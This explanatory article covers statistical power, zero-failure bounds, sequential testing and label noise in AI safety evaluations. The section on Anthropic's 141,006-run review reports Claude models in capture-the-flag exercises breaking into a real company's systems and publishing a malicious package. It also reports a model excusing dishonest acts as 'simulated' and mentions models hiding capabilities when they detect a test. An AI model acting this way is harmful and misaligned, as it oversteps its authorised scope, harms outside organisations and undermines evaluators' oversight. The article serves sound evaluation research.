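# Statistical power and label noise in detecting rare harmful behaviours in AI evaluations

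## Why are rare harmful behaviours hard to detect in an evaluation?

A safety evaluation, usually run before release, tests how often an AI model does something its developer considers harmful, such as giving instructions for a weapon or breaking into a computer system without permission. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, normally draw their output at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The same model can therefore refuse a request a thousand times and comply on the next attempt. Evaluators have to infer from a limited number of attempts how the model will behave over far more. This is hardest when the harmful behaviour is rare, because most evaluations then contain few or no examples of it.

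### From a prompt to a reported rate

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. One asks how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. In each run, the evaluators send a request to the model and record the reply. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels the run as harmful or harmless. Here the judge was a fine-tuned model that scored each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted any score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The reported rate is the number of harmful labels divided by the number of runs.

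A failure is a run in which the model shows the behaviour being tested. The failure rate is the true probability that a run is a failure, and it has a definite value only for a stated model, source of prompts and definition of harm. For instance, lowering the judge's cut-off from 0.75 to 0.5 widens the definition of harm, which can raise the number of failures counted but not lower it. The reported rate is an estimate of the failure rate, and it can differ from the true rate because the number of failures in a given set of runs varies by chance and because judges make mistakes.

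Chance affects an evaluation's result twice, through the choice of prompts and through the reply to each prompt. Many evaluations take only one or a few replies per prompt, so they reveal little about how much replies to the same prompt vary. Angell and colleagues compared a single "greedy" reply to each of 313 requests, for which the model picks the most probable next word fragment at every step, with 10,000 random replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy replies were harmful for 1.6% of the requests (5 of 313), but after 10,000 replies it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so the greedy replies did not show this difference between the two models.

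Each percentage counts a request the same whether the model complied once in 10,000 replies or every time, so none of them is a failure rate. Some of the single hits may also be the judge's mistakes, since it had more than three million replies per model to label. The experiment is still good evidence that many requests have a small chance of producing a harmful reply, and that sampling one reply per request will almost never reveal it.

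### The vocabulary of a statistical test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model's failure rate is above 10%. They run it 20 times, with a new prompt each time and a judge that makes no mistakes. Each run is one trial, the unit they count as one independent observation. A run is not always a separate trial. Twenty runs of a single prompt give less information about prompts in general than one run each of twenty prompts, and when a team of attackers bases each attempt on the previous one, the whole campaign may have to count as one trial.

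The evaluators decide in advance to conclude that the rate is above 10% if they see five or more failures in 20 trials. A model whose rate is exactly 10% fails that often about 4.3% of the time, and a model with a lower rate does so less often. The rule therefore meets a significance level of 5%, which means that the probability of a false positive is at most 5%. A cut-off of four failures would not meet it, because a model with a rate of exactly 10% fails four or more times about 13% of the time.

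Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. If the model's true failure rate is 30%, the five-failure rule has a power of 76%. If the true rate is 15%, which is 1.5 times the limit, the power drops to 17%, and the evaluators will miss the excess about five times in six. A power figure is therefore incomplete without the size of the effect that the evaluators hope to detect.

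Suppose the evaluators run the test and see six failures in 20 trials. The reported rate is 30%, and the 95% confidence interval, by the exact binomial method, runs from 12% to 54%. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate, given the data. The "95%" means that if the evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With only 20 trials, the estimate is imprecise even for a fairly common behaviour.

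### The scale of a test and the scale of deployment

With a failure rate *p* and *n* independent runs, the expected number of failures is *np*, and the probability of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues describe a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It fails once a day on average, but the chance of at least one failure on any particular day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or more. Their footnote treats the expected number of failures and the probability of at least one as roughly equal, which holds only when *np* is well below 1. In a test of 1,000 runs, the same model has only a 0.1% chance of failing even once.

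| Failure rate | Expected failures in a test of 1,000 runs | Chance of seeing at least one in the test | Average failures per day at 1 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 |

A deployment may handle far more than a million queries a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations that cover thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries every day. At a billion queries a day, the model in the bottom row fails about 1,000 times daily. A test without failures therefore does not show that the failure rate is zero. Evaluators cannot always run enough extra tests to match deployment, because a run may take far longer than a single chat reply. Some of the agent runs in the case below took between 10 and 34 hours.

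The arithmetic assumes that runs are independent and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment queries. The second assumption is more likely to fail, because users bring situations that the test designers did not anticipate. Adding more prompts like those already in the test does not show how the model behaves in those situations.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

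Both difficulties appear in a review that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made of its own evaluations in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity evaluations for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

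In all three, the task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

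Anthropic identified all three of these incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest one occurred in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, which occurred in January and was discovered in August, about seven months later. The July search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it.

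The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This figure is misleading as a failure rate because the runs mixed different models and tasks, so it doesn't describe any single model or source of prompts. Four of the six runs were repetitions of one exercise and hit the same company, which makes them weaker evidence than four separate discoveries. The count also depends on what counts as harm. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that Anthropic considers much less severe, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Including such cases would change the count.

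After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the search method well. A method that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, if each detection were independent.

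More runs of the same kind might not have given an earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it built a simulated exercise like this, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The company warns against reading this as a deployment rate, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. Even so, the experiment suggests that a behaviour can be very rare across many runs but common in those that share certain conditions.

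### Three questions that need different statistics

Evaluators who ask how safe a model is may mean any of three questions, and data useful for answering one can be nearly useless for another.

A developer deciding on a release usually wants to know whether a single model's failure rate is below some limit. The main mistake to avoid is false certification, which means declaring the failure rate acceptably low when it is not. Because the decision depends on the absolute failure rate, an unrepresentative set of prompts can make the result unreliable however many runs there are.

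When a developer has retrained a model and wants to know whether the new version fails less often than the old one, only the relative failure rates matter. In the simulated exercise just described, Anthropic also ran newer models and reported, from 150 runs, severely harmful actions in 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The auditor's provocation probably inflates all three figures, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points. The gap between 31% and 33% amounts to about three runs in 150, and a repetition could easily reverse it. A model can also fail less often than its predecessor and still fail far too often to release, as Anthropic's own concern about the newer models' results implies.

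Evaluators may also want to know whether failures are more common in some group of runs, such as one type of task or one test environment, than in the rest. This is called enrichment. Anthropic found an example when it searched Mythos 5's training for episodes where the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. About 0.025% of all training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, showed this behaviour. Within certain interactive computer and website tasks, the estimated share was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late in training. The higher share in these tasks helped show engineers where to look, which the overall figure would have done little to do. Some of the tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. Such a finding can be useful even when the failure rate in deployment is unknown.

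### The running example

We can compare the answers to these questions using one imaginary case. For a fixed source of prompts and a fixed definition of harm, a model fails in 1 of 1,000 runs. The judge that labels its runs flags 90% of the real failures (its true positive rate) and 1% of the harmless runs (its false positive rate). In a real evaluation, all three numbers would be unknown at the outset. Evaluators can directly observe the flag rate, which is the share of all runs that the judge flags, and must infer the failure rate from it.

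## What can be concluded when no failure is seen?

Suppose evaluators run the model from the running example 520 times and see no failures. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that the runs are independent. The model fails in 1 of 1,000 runs, so each run is harmless with probability 0.999, and the chance of seeing no failures in 520 runs is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%.

If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Evaluators know *n* but not *p*, so they must infer which values of *p* could plausibly have produced zero failures.

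### The upper bound after a clean result

A model with a 1% failure rate would produce 520 clean runs in a row only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate. It is weaker evidence against lower rates. The conventional 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result has a 5% probability. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for 520 runs is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At any higher rate, the evaluators would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

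This bound is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a method from 1934 that works for any number of failures. The bound is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur 5% of the time. For 520 runs, it is 0.57% with no failures and 0.91% with one. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which splits the 5% between the two ends. The upper end of that interval for 0 failures in 520 runs is 0.71%, so evaluators need to state which kind they used.

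The textbook formula for a confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, does not work when no failures are seen. The estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in an emergency medicine journal, warns that such approximate methods do not apply when a study records no adverse events, and that researchers often leave the interval out.

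When *p* is small, the exact bound is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*) and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. For 520 clean runs, the rule gives 0.58%. It is slightly too high in small samples, giving 15% for 20 clean runs when the exact bound is 13.9%.

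### How many clean runs rule out 1 in 1,000?

To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the 95% level, the evaluators need enough clean runs to bring 0.999ⁿ down to 0.05. That takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2 runs, which rounds up to 2,995. The number grows in proportion as the rate falls, so excluding 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often models with various failure rates would get through tests of various sizes without a failure:

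| True failure rate | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If evaluators approve every model that shows no failures, the percentages in any row with an unacceptable failure rate are probabilities of false certification, that is, of approving a model with that rate. The probability that an approved model is unsafe is different, because it also depends on the proportion of tested models that are unsafe.

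Kaur compared eight public test sets with these requirements. If no failure is seen, seven are large enough to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to exclude 1 in 1,000. The largest has 2,100 items and is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, which does not try to elicit harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items.

### The risk of rejecting an acceptable model

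A rule that approves a model only after 2,995 runs without a failure has less than a 5% chance of approving a model whose true failure rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000. It also rejects many models with rates well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of being rejected, and one with a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance.

Evaluators can reduce this second error by running more trials and allowing a small number of failures. The same calculation as before gives the largest number they can allow. To allow one failure, they need 4,742 runs, so that the probability of seeing zero or one failures is at most 5% if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

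| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of approval at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The evaluators have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 clean runs, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4,742 runs because the second row permits one failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass at either stage, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Retesting after unsuccessful fixes raises the chance further. If a developer patches a model ten times without changing its failure rate, and reruns the 2,995-run test each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40%.

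*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026, presented at ICML) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators assume that the failure rate is at or above a safety threshold, and reject that assumption only if a rate that high would rarely produce so few failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied such tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a dangerous capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

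### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators who want to check results as they come in need a test designed for that. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares an acceptable failure rate with an unacceptable one and updates a score after each run. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Each run adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its outcome at the acceptable rate and the probability at the unacceptable rate. The evaluators approve the model if the score rises to an upper boundary, reject it if the score falls to a lower one, and otherwise continue testing.

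If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, each harmless run adds ln(0.9999/0.999), or about 0.0009, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each failure subtracts ln 10, or about 2.30. If the evaluators aim for a 5% probability of each kind of error, Wald's boundaries are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for approval and −2.94 for rejection. They approve the model after 3,270 runs without a failure. One failure along the way postpones approval to run 5,828. A second failure leads to immediate rejection if it comes within the first 1,846 runs, and otherwise postpones approval to run 8,386.

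Wald's boundaries are approximate. In this example, the actual error probabilities are about 5.1% for false certification and 2.4% for rejecting a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. These are close to the error probabilities of the fixed plan with 6,294 runs and two failures allowed. Testing a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 4,150 runs on average, roughly a third fewer than the fixed plan, although about 7% of such tests take more runs than the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent, which is consistent with this calculation.

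A sequential test needs at least 2,995 clean runs to approve a model at the same level of protection, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete any smaller number of runs without a failure more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests save runs compared with longer fixed plans that allow some failures.

### How far a clean result shifts belief

An upper bound identifies the failure rates at which a clean result would be surprising, but not how much more probable that result would be at some lower rate. Kaur argues that this comparison determines how strong the result is as evidence. Suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The chance of 520 clean runs is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate. An evaluator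 who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

The same calculation for 2,995 clean runs gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. A clean result is only modest evidence for 1 in 2,000 because a model with that rate would also usually fail at least once in 2,995 runs. This is true even though the test "excludes" 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the alternative is 1 in 10,000, the probability of the higher rate falls to 6%. Kaur uses a ratio of two between the rates because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. That choice suits claims about an improvement better than release decisions, for which the alternative may be a far lower rate.

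The shift in odds that a regulator should demand depends on the stakes. In Kaur's scheme, a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, should demand a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If an unsafe model fails in 1 in 1,000 runs and a safe one in 1 in 2,000, this takes 9,204 clean runs, about three times as many as are needed for a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

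Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. In 520 runs, a single failure multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30, so the failure is stronger evidence. If the lower rate is kept at half the higher one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. Kaur concludes that above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure.

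In 520 runs, a clean result and a single failure can both favour the lower of two failure rates. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and a single failure divides them by about 7, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. Kaur's formulas show that, when one rate is twice the other, a single failure favours the higher rate only if that rate is below about 1 in 375. However, a single reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no clean result can disprove.

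### The influence of prior beliefs

Kaur's comparison allows only two failure rates. A Bayesian analysis can spread the evaluators' initial belief over all rates from 0 to 1 and update it with the test results. The initial belief is usually described by a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* runs. After *n* clean runs the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the probability that the next run is a failure is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

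When a test produces plenty of failures, reasonable choices of *a* and *b* usually lead to similar answers. After zero failures they do not. Here are four starting beliefs, each updated with the same 520 clean runs:

| Starting belief | Chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, before the test | After 520 clean runs | 95% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 0.1% | 41% | 0.57% |
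| Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common "neutral" choice | 2% | 69% | 0.37% |
| Beta(1, 999), average rate 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 78% | 0.20% |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9), average rate 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 95% | 0.09% |

After only 520 runs without a failure, evaluators who start with the last of these beliefs can claim 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they were already 83% confident before the first run. The last two beliefs have the same average rate, and the last one represents only a tenth as many earlier runs. It still gives a smaller upper limit on the rate because it places most of its probability very close to zero.

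Winkler and colleagues show the same sensitivity with a medical example. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on X-rays, causes serious reactions in 15 of 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. With a prior whose average is the old agent's risk, and which assigns a 95% chance to the true risk being below five times that figure, the upper bound is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high. They conclude that analysts should use an informative prior and report the full distribution, since supposedly neutral priors differ from one another and place half their probability on absurd rates above 50%.

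They add that using a cautious upper bound in later calculations can understate a risk. In their example, a newborn girl was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. If doctors set the test's false positive rate at its upper bound, the calculated probability that she has the disorder is under 2%. If they use the average of the updated distribution instead, it is about 5%. An evaluator who assumes the worst about a judge's false positive rate would likewise think each flag less likely to be correct.

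The case for informative priors is weaker for AI models than for drugs. An older drug of the same type is a reasonable guide to a new one, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. The developer who chooses the prior may also have a commercial interest in the result. If an evaluation report gives the standard upper bound alongside results for several priors, readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

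### Failure rates too low to test

For any fixed budget, some failure rates are so low that seeing no failures is almost no evidence against them. Kaur's main example assumes that evaluators can afford 100,000 runs and compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. Even if all 100,000 runs are free of failures, the odds of the higher rate against the lower fall by half or more only if the higher rate is at least about 1 in 72,000.

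Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, describes the mathematics as elementary and says only its application to evaluation design is new. The boundary depends on three assumptions. If evaluators demand a hundredfold shift instead of a twofold one, it moves up to about 1 in 11,000. If the alternative is a rate of practically zero, it moves down to 1 in 144,000. The third assumption, the budget, is the least certain. Angell and colleagues sampled three million replies per model, so such numbers are feasible for short chat replies. For agent tasks that take ten hours each, 100,000 runs would take 114 years of running time.

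Software engineers met the same limit three decades earlier. Regulators required the critical systems of civil aircraft to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take 114 years. Removing faults and extrapolating the improvement did not help enough, because finding the last important fault would still take tens of thousands of years or more.

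Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from test records. After 40 failures and repairs, one command and control system had been tested for 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure. After 130, it had been tested for 70 times that estimate. Engineers find and fix the common faults first, so each further improvement takes more testing than the last. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can gain confidence in the repair only through another long period without failures. Similarly, clean runs of an AI model do not count as trials of a retrained version.

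The aircraft requirement was not unreasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But testing alone could not show that a system met it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 has since acknowledged that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate through probabilistic testing.

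Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Language models share part of this advantage, because evaluators can run many copies at once without waiting for real users. This makes it practical to test for limits such as 1 in 10,000 when replies are short, but halving the limit still doubles the number of runs needed.

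### Positive controls and the choice of prompts

A more effective procedure can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur describes a red-teaming campaign, in which a team tries to make the model misbehave, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign would therefore fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to lower the odds as much. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

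Evaluators therefore need to know how often their procedure succeeds on a model that has the harmful capability. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have that capability. Without one, evaluators cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attack is ineffective. The control also needs enough trials. If ten independent campaigns against the reference model all succeed, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is still only 74%. If the success rate is 74% rather than 90%, one unsuccessful campaign against the new model lowers the odds by a factor of about 3.5 instead of nine. Evaluators also have to estimate how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models, which is harder because they must first establish that some model is acceptable. If the model under test recognises an evaluation and hides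 a capability that the reference model displays, the control will make the procedure seem more effective than it is.

All these results also depend on how evaluators choose the trials. The stated bounds are too low if the judge misses failures or if runs are correlated, since correlated runs carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Even with perfect labels and independent trials, the conclusions apply only to the source the prompts were drawn from. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that random sampling can establish a model's average performance on the sampled distribution, whatever the model's internal structure. For several user groups with nothing in common, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of groups.

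A claim that no possible input makes a model fail is much harder to support. Wu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of models, tests that observe only inputs and outputs cannot in general verify such a claim, because the model may fail only on a small set of inputs that the evaluators never try. Finding such a set by testing would take roughly as many queries as the number of possible inputs divided by the size of the set. This is infeasible for prompts of any realistic length, so an evaluation that finds no failures can support an upper bound on the average failure rate, but not a claim that failure is impossible.

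## How many runs does it take to show that one model fails less often than another?

Suppose a developer retrains the model from the running example and hopes that its failure rate has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Developers advertise improvements of about this size. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *Claude 2*, described the model as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than its predecessor on an internal set of harmful prompts. To show that such a difference is real, evaluators have to measure two failure rates, and chance affects both measurements. Suppose again that the judge makes no mistakes. Labelling errors would increase all the numbers below.

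### From a difference to a number of runs

Call the old model's failure rate *p*₁ and the new model's *p*₂, and suppose that evaluators run each model *n* times on separately drawn prompts. Each measured rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of independent measurements add up, so the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

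In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluators conclude that the new model is better if the measured difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the models were equally safe, chance would produce such a difference 5% of the time. For a power of 80%, the measured difference must pass this cut-off in 80% of repetitions, which requires the true difference to lie another 0.842 standard errors above it. The true difference must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors. Squaring 2.487 gives 6.18, and solving for *n* gives

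*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with a one-sided test, evaluators need 3,679 runs per model, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new model being worse, raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.960 and needs 4,670 runs per model. In the running example, a one-sided test needs about 37,100 runs per model.

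| Old failure rate | Runs per model to detect a 10% reduction | A halving | A 90% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,600 | 340 | 76 |
| 1% | 116,000 | 3,680 | 830 |
| 0.1% | 1,170,000 | 37,100 | 8,390 |

Each tenfold fall in the failure rate multiplies the number of runs by about ten. When both rates are small, the term in square brackets is almost equal to *p*₁ + *p*₂, so it shrinks in proportion to the rate, while the squared difference in the denominator shrinks with the square of the rate. When the new model halves the failure rate, the formula reduces to about 37/*p*₁, so the old model has to fail about 37 times and the new one about 18 times, however small *p*₁ is.

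Comparing models takes far fewer runs when the behaviour is common. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) planned for 796 observations per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%, with a two-sided test and 80% power. That is a difference of 7 percentage points, compared with 0.05 percentage points in the running example.

Comparing two models also takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, while the comparison in the running example takes about 12 times as many runs for each model. Kaur notes that a test set can therefore be large enough to certify a model at a given rate but too small to show an improvement from that rate.

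Evaluators need fewer runs if they already know the old model's failure rate precisely, for instance from years of use. They can then run only the new model, about 19,400 times, and conclude that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 if it fails at most 12 times. The old rate must come from the same source of prompts and the same judge, because a change in either could make the models' measured rates differ.

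### Small counts and Fisher's exact test

The formula treats the difference between two measured rates as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when there are few failures. Suppose evaluators run each model 520 times, and the old model fails three times while the new one never fails. The usual test, the two-proportion z-test, relies on this approximation and gives a p-value of 4.1%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models have the same failure rate. At the 5% level, the evaluators would conclude that the new model fails less often.

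Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. Evaluators take the total of three failures as given and calculate the probability that all three would fall among the old model's 520 runs, out of 1,040, if both models had the same failure rate. That probability is (520/1,040) × (519/1,039) × (518/1,038), or 12.5%, three times the z-test's figure. With equal numbers of runs, the smallest result that is significant in a one-sided test is five failures against none, which has a p-value of 3.1%. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 fails five or more times in 520 runs in only about one in 5,000 tests. A test of this size therefore has practically no chance of detecting the improvement in the running example.

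Fisher's test is conservative. If both models fail in 1% of runs and each gets 250 runs, it wrongly finds an improvement only about 1% of the time, below the 5% that the significance level allows. The z-test does so about 5% of the time, so its overall error rate is acceptable here, even though it overstates the evidence from a result such as three failures against none. To reach 80% power with Fisher's test, evaluators need about 11% more runs than the formula gives. The total is roughly 4,070 runs per model to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and 41,000 to detect a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%.

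The power of an exact test also goes up and down slightly as runs are added, because failures come in whole numbers. *KinyaMed* (2026), which sets sample sizes for evaluating a medical language system, therefore requires 80% power at the chosen size and at each of the next nine sizes.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the normal approximation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, recommends that language model evaluations use standard errors based on the approximation, paired comparisons, corrections for related questions, and a power calculation before the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept most of these aims but object to the approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained the true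 rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for the difference between two models did worse in smaller samples.

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so most of their simulated behaviours were common. For a rare failure, even a few thousand runs can be a small sample, because precision depends on the number of failures. They recommend a Bayesian comparison that starts with all rates equally likely. If the old model fails three times in 520 runs and the new one fails in none of its 520, this comparison gives a 94% probability that the old model has the higher failure rate. Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis that starts from the belief that the old model never fails and the new one always does, and it gives a probability of 87.5%.

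The Bayesian intervals performed well in the main simulations partly because the true rates came from the same distribution that the analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than normal-approximation intervals when the rates came from other distributions. With only three failures in total, however, the interval still depends a good deal on the starting belief, as it does when there are no failures.

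### The power of eight public test sets

Kaur calculated how often eight public test sets would reveal a halving of the failure rate from 1%. None reached 80% power. The results for the smallest set, the largest and two widely cited sets of harmful requests were:

| Test set | Items | What it measures | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Unnecessary refusal of safe prompts | 14.9% |
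| HarmBench | 400 | Compliance with harmful requests | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Compliance with harmful requests | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Multiple-choice safety knowledge | 59.3% |

The number of items is the only input that differs between the sets. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every set, based on published estimates, and simulated each comparison 8,000 times with a one-sided z-test at the 5% level. At a failure rate of 8%, half the sets have adequate power, which agrees with the formula's requirement of about 430 runs per model.

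The eight sets measure different things, so the figures can't be used to rank them. A "failure" on XSTest is a refusal to answer a harmless question, so halving that rate would not make a model less harmful. A wrong multiple-choice answer on SafetyBench is not a harmful act either. Kaur acknowledges this and defends the comparison on the grounds that people cite all eight sets to support the same kind of deployment claim. These differences don't affect the arithmetic, because any comparison with 250 to 2,100 independent runs per model would have about the same power at these rates.

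The lowest figure, 14.9% for XSTest, is also too high. With 250 runs per model, most of the z-test's power comes from results such as three failures against none, which are not significant under Fisher's exact test. Under that test, the power falls to about 3.6%.

### Giving both models the same prompts

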